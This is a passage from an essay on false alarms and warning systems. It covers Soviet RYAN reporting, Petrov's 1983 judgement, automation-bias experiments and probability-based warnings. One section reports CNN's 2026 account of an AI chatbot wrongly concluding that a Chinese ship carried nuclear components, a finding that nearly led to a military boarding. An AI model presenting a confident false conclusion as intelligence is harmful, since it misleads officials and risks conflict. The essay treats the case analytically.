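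Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that officers who did not expect an attack still reported the signs Moscow had asked for. Moscow treated their reports as evidence, and this kept the programme going. Moscow also asked for the price paid to blood donors, not knowing that British donors were unpaid. The many reports were far from independent, because every office was answering the same questions for the same anxious superiors.

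In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its forces on higher alert. Historians disagree about how dangerous the situation became. A US presidential advisory board concluded in 1990 that Soviet fear of an attack had probably been genuine, but some later historians doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected one.

Six weeks before the exercise, on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites when the system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles several minutes later, showed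 nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had fooled the satellites.

Petrov is a good example of how to check a machine's warning, since he asked what a real attack would look like and whether a separate sensor agreed. But he later said he had been only about half sure, and a less sceptical officer might have passed the alarm up the chain. One success cannot show how often people in his position would get it right, though many people cite it as proof that a human should check the machine.

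### A false report about a Chinese ship

Citing four unnamed people familiar with the episode, CNN reported in September 2026 that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring because of a false intelligence report. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

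The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and the military circulated it. Aircraft were already flying and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

This episode shows how far a false alarm can spread when it looks like an ordinary report. It cannot count as evidence for or against any forecasting system, because the false claim was about a cargo, nobody was forecasting a war, and the chatbot gave no probability of an attack.

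One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic crisis. Later articles, including The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeat CNN's account without independently confirming it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to the same sources, comparable errors had happened before and the military had no joint guidelines for catching them.

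### Automation bias

Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with help from an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were reliable.

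The simulated-cockpit results come from students and may not apply to intelligence officers, but more recent work points the same way. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task with a security setting. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore make an analyst more likely to rely on AI too much.

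Language models may make the problem worse because they write fluently. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes research at the Wharton business school in which users gradually spent less effort checking a language model's answers, and a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. A former senior military official told Defense One that safeguards may not exist because the Pentagon is deploying the models so quickly.

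Experience probably explains much of the apparent contradiction between automation bias and the cry-wolf effect. The volunteers in the Bliss experiment heard dozens of alarms and learned how often they were false. An official who receives a rare, well-formatted report has no such record. A system that forecasts war would raise few alarms that anyone could check, so its users might trust it too much at first and then abandon it after its first obvious mistake.

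### Graded warnings and other remedies

The best-tested remedy is to give a probability instead of a yes-or-no alarm. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss varied by round and averaged 50%. Some students saw the probability for each round, some saw only a recommendation calculated from it, some saw both, and some saw neither. The table shows how often they made the better choice when protection cost 75 tokens.

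| Better choice | No forecast | Recommendation only | Probability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for protection | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| Take the risk | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |

Students were reluctant to pay, and probabilities persuaded them much better than recommendations alone. The difference seems to come partly from the cry-wolf effect. Other things being equal, each earlier wrong forecast reduced the odds of following the next advice to pay by about 9% among students who saw only recommendations and by about 5% among those who saw probabilities. In a second study, explaining how the recommendations were calculated did little to help. In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting game, students who saw the chance of frost also followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

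These games suit probability forecasts better than war would, because the students' probabilities were exact and losses were common enough for them to see that the numbers were sound. Low probabilities can also encourage people to do nothing. In an earlier version of the road-salting game, students who saw a 17% to 23% chance of frost salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice. An official who reads that the chance of attack this week is 3.5% may react in the same way. Adding that this is 18 times the usual risk might help, but such comparisons can also make people too cautious, and nobody seems to have tested them on warnings of war.

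The level on a graded scale also has to change, because a permanent warning gives people no reason to act on any particular day. From 2002 to 2011 the US government published a five-colour scale for the threat of terrorism, and the national level never fell below the middle colour.

Publishing a count of false alarms would help users judge how much to trust a system and discourage both automation bias and excessive disappointment. US intelligence agencies would first have to start keeping that count. The tornado surveys suggest that publication alone isn't enough, because the weather service keeps such records and the public still badly underestimated the number. Each alert would need to include the figure, for example "four of the last 30 alerts at this level preceded an attack". The count should separate alerts caused by faulty data from those that correctly detected preparations for an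 attack that never came, because only alerts caused by faulty data show that the sensors or software need fixing.

False alarms are easier to tolerate when the response is cheap and easy to reverse. The precautions Israel could have taken on 7 October met both conditions, but its mobilisation in May 1973 did not. The Ukrainian data also suggest keeping alarms short and local, because responses weakened most where people had spent longest under alarm. Even a cheap response has a drawback if it becomes so routine that an enemy can predict it.

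Independent confirmation would have stopped the report about the Chinese ship much sooner, and it supported Petrov's judgement within minutes. But requiring confirmation makes a real attack easier to miss. If two independent sensors each detect 90% of attacks, they will both detect the same attack only 81% of the time. On 7 October, spotters looking across the Gaza fence saw nothing unusual while Hamas was preparing out of sight, and the lack of confirmation reassured people.

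The two remedies work better together. Officials could take inexpensive precautions on the first signal and require confirmation only for steps that are costly or hard to reverse. That would have meant following the Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 while someone checked its manifest, and moving troops towards the fence at 3:03 a.m. in 2023 while the spotters kept watching.
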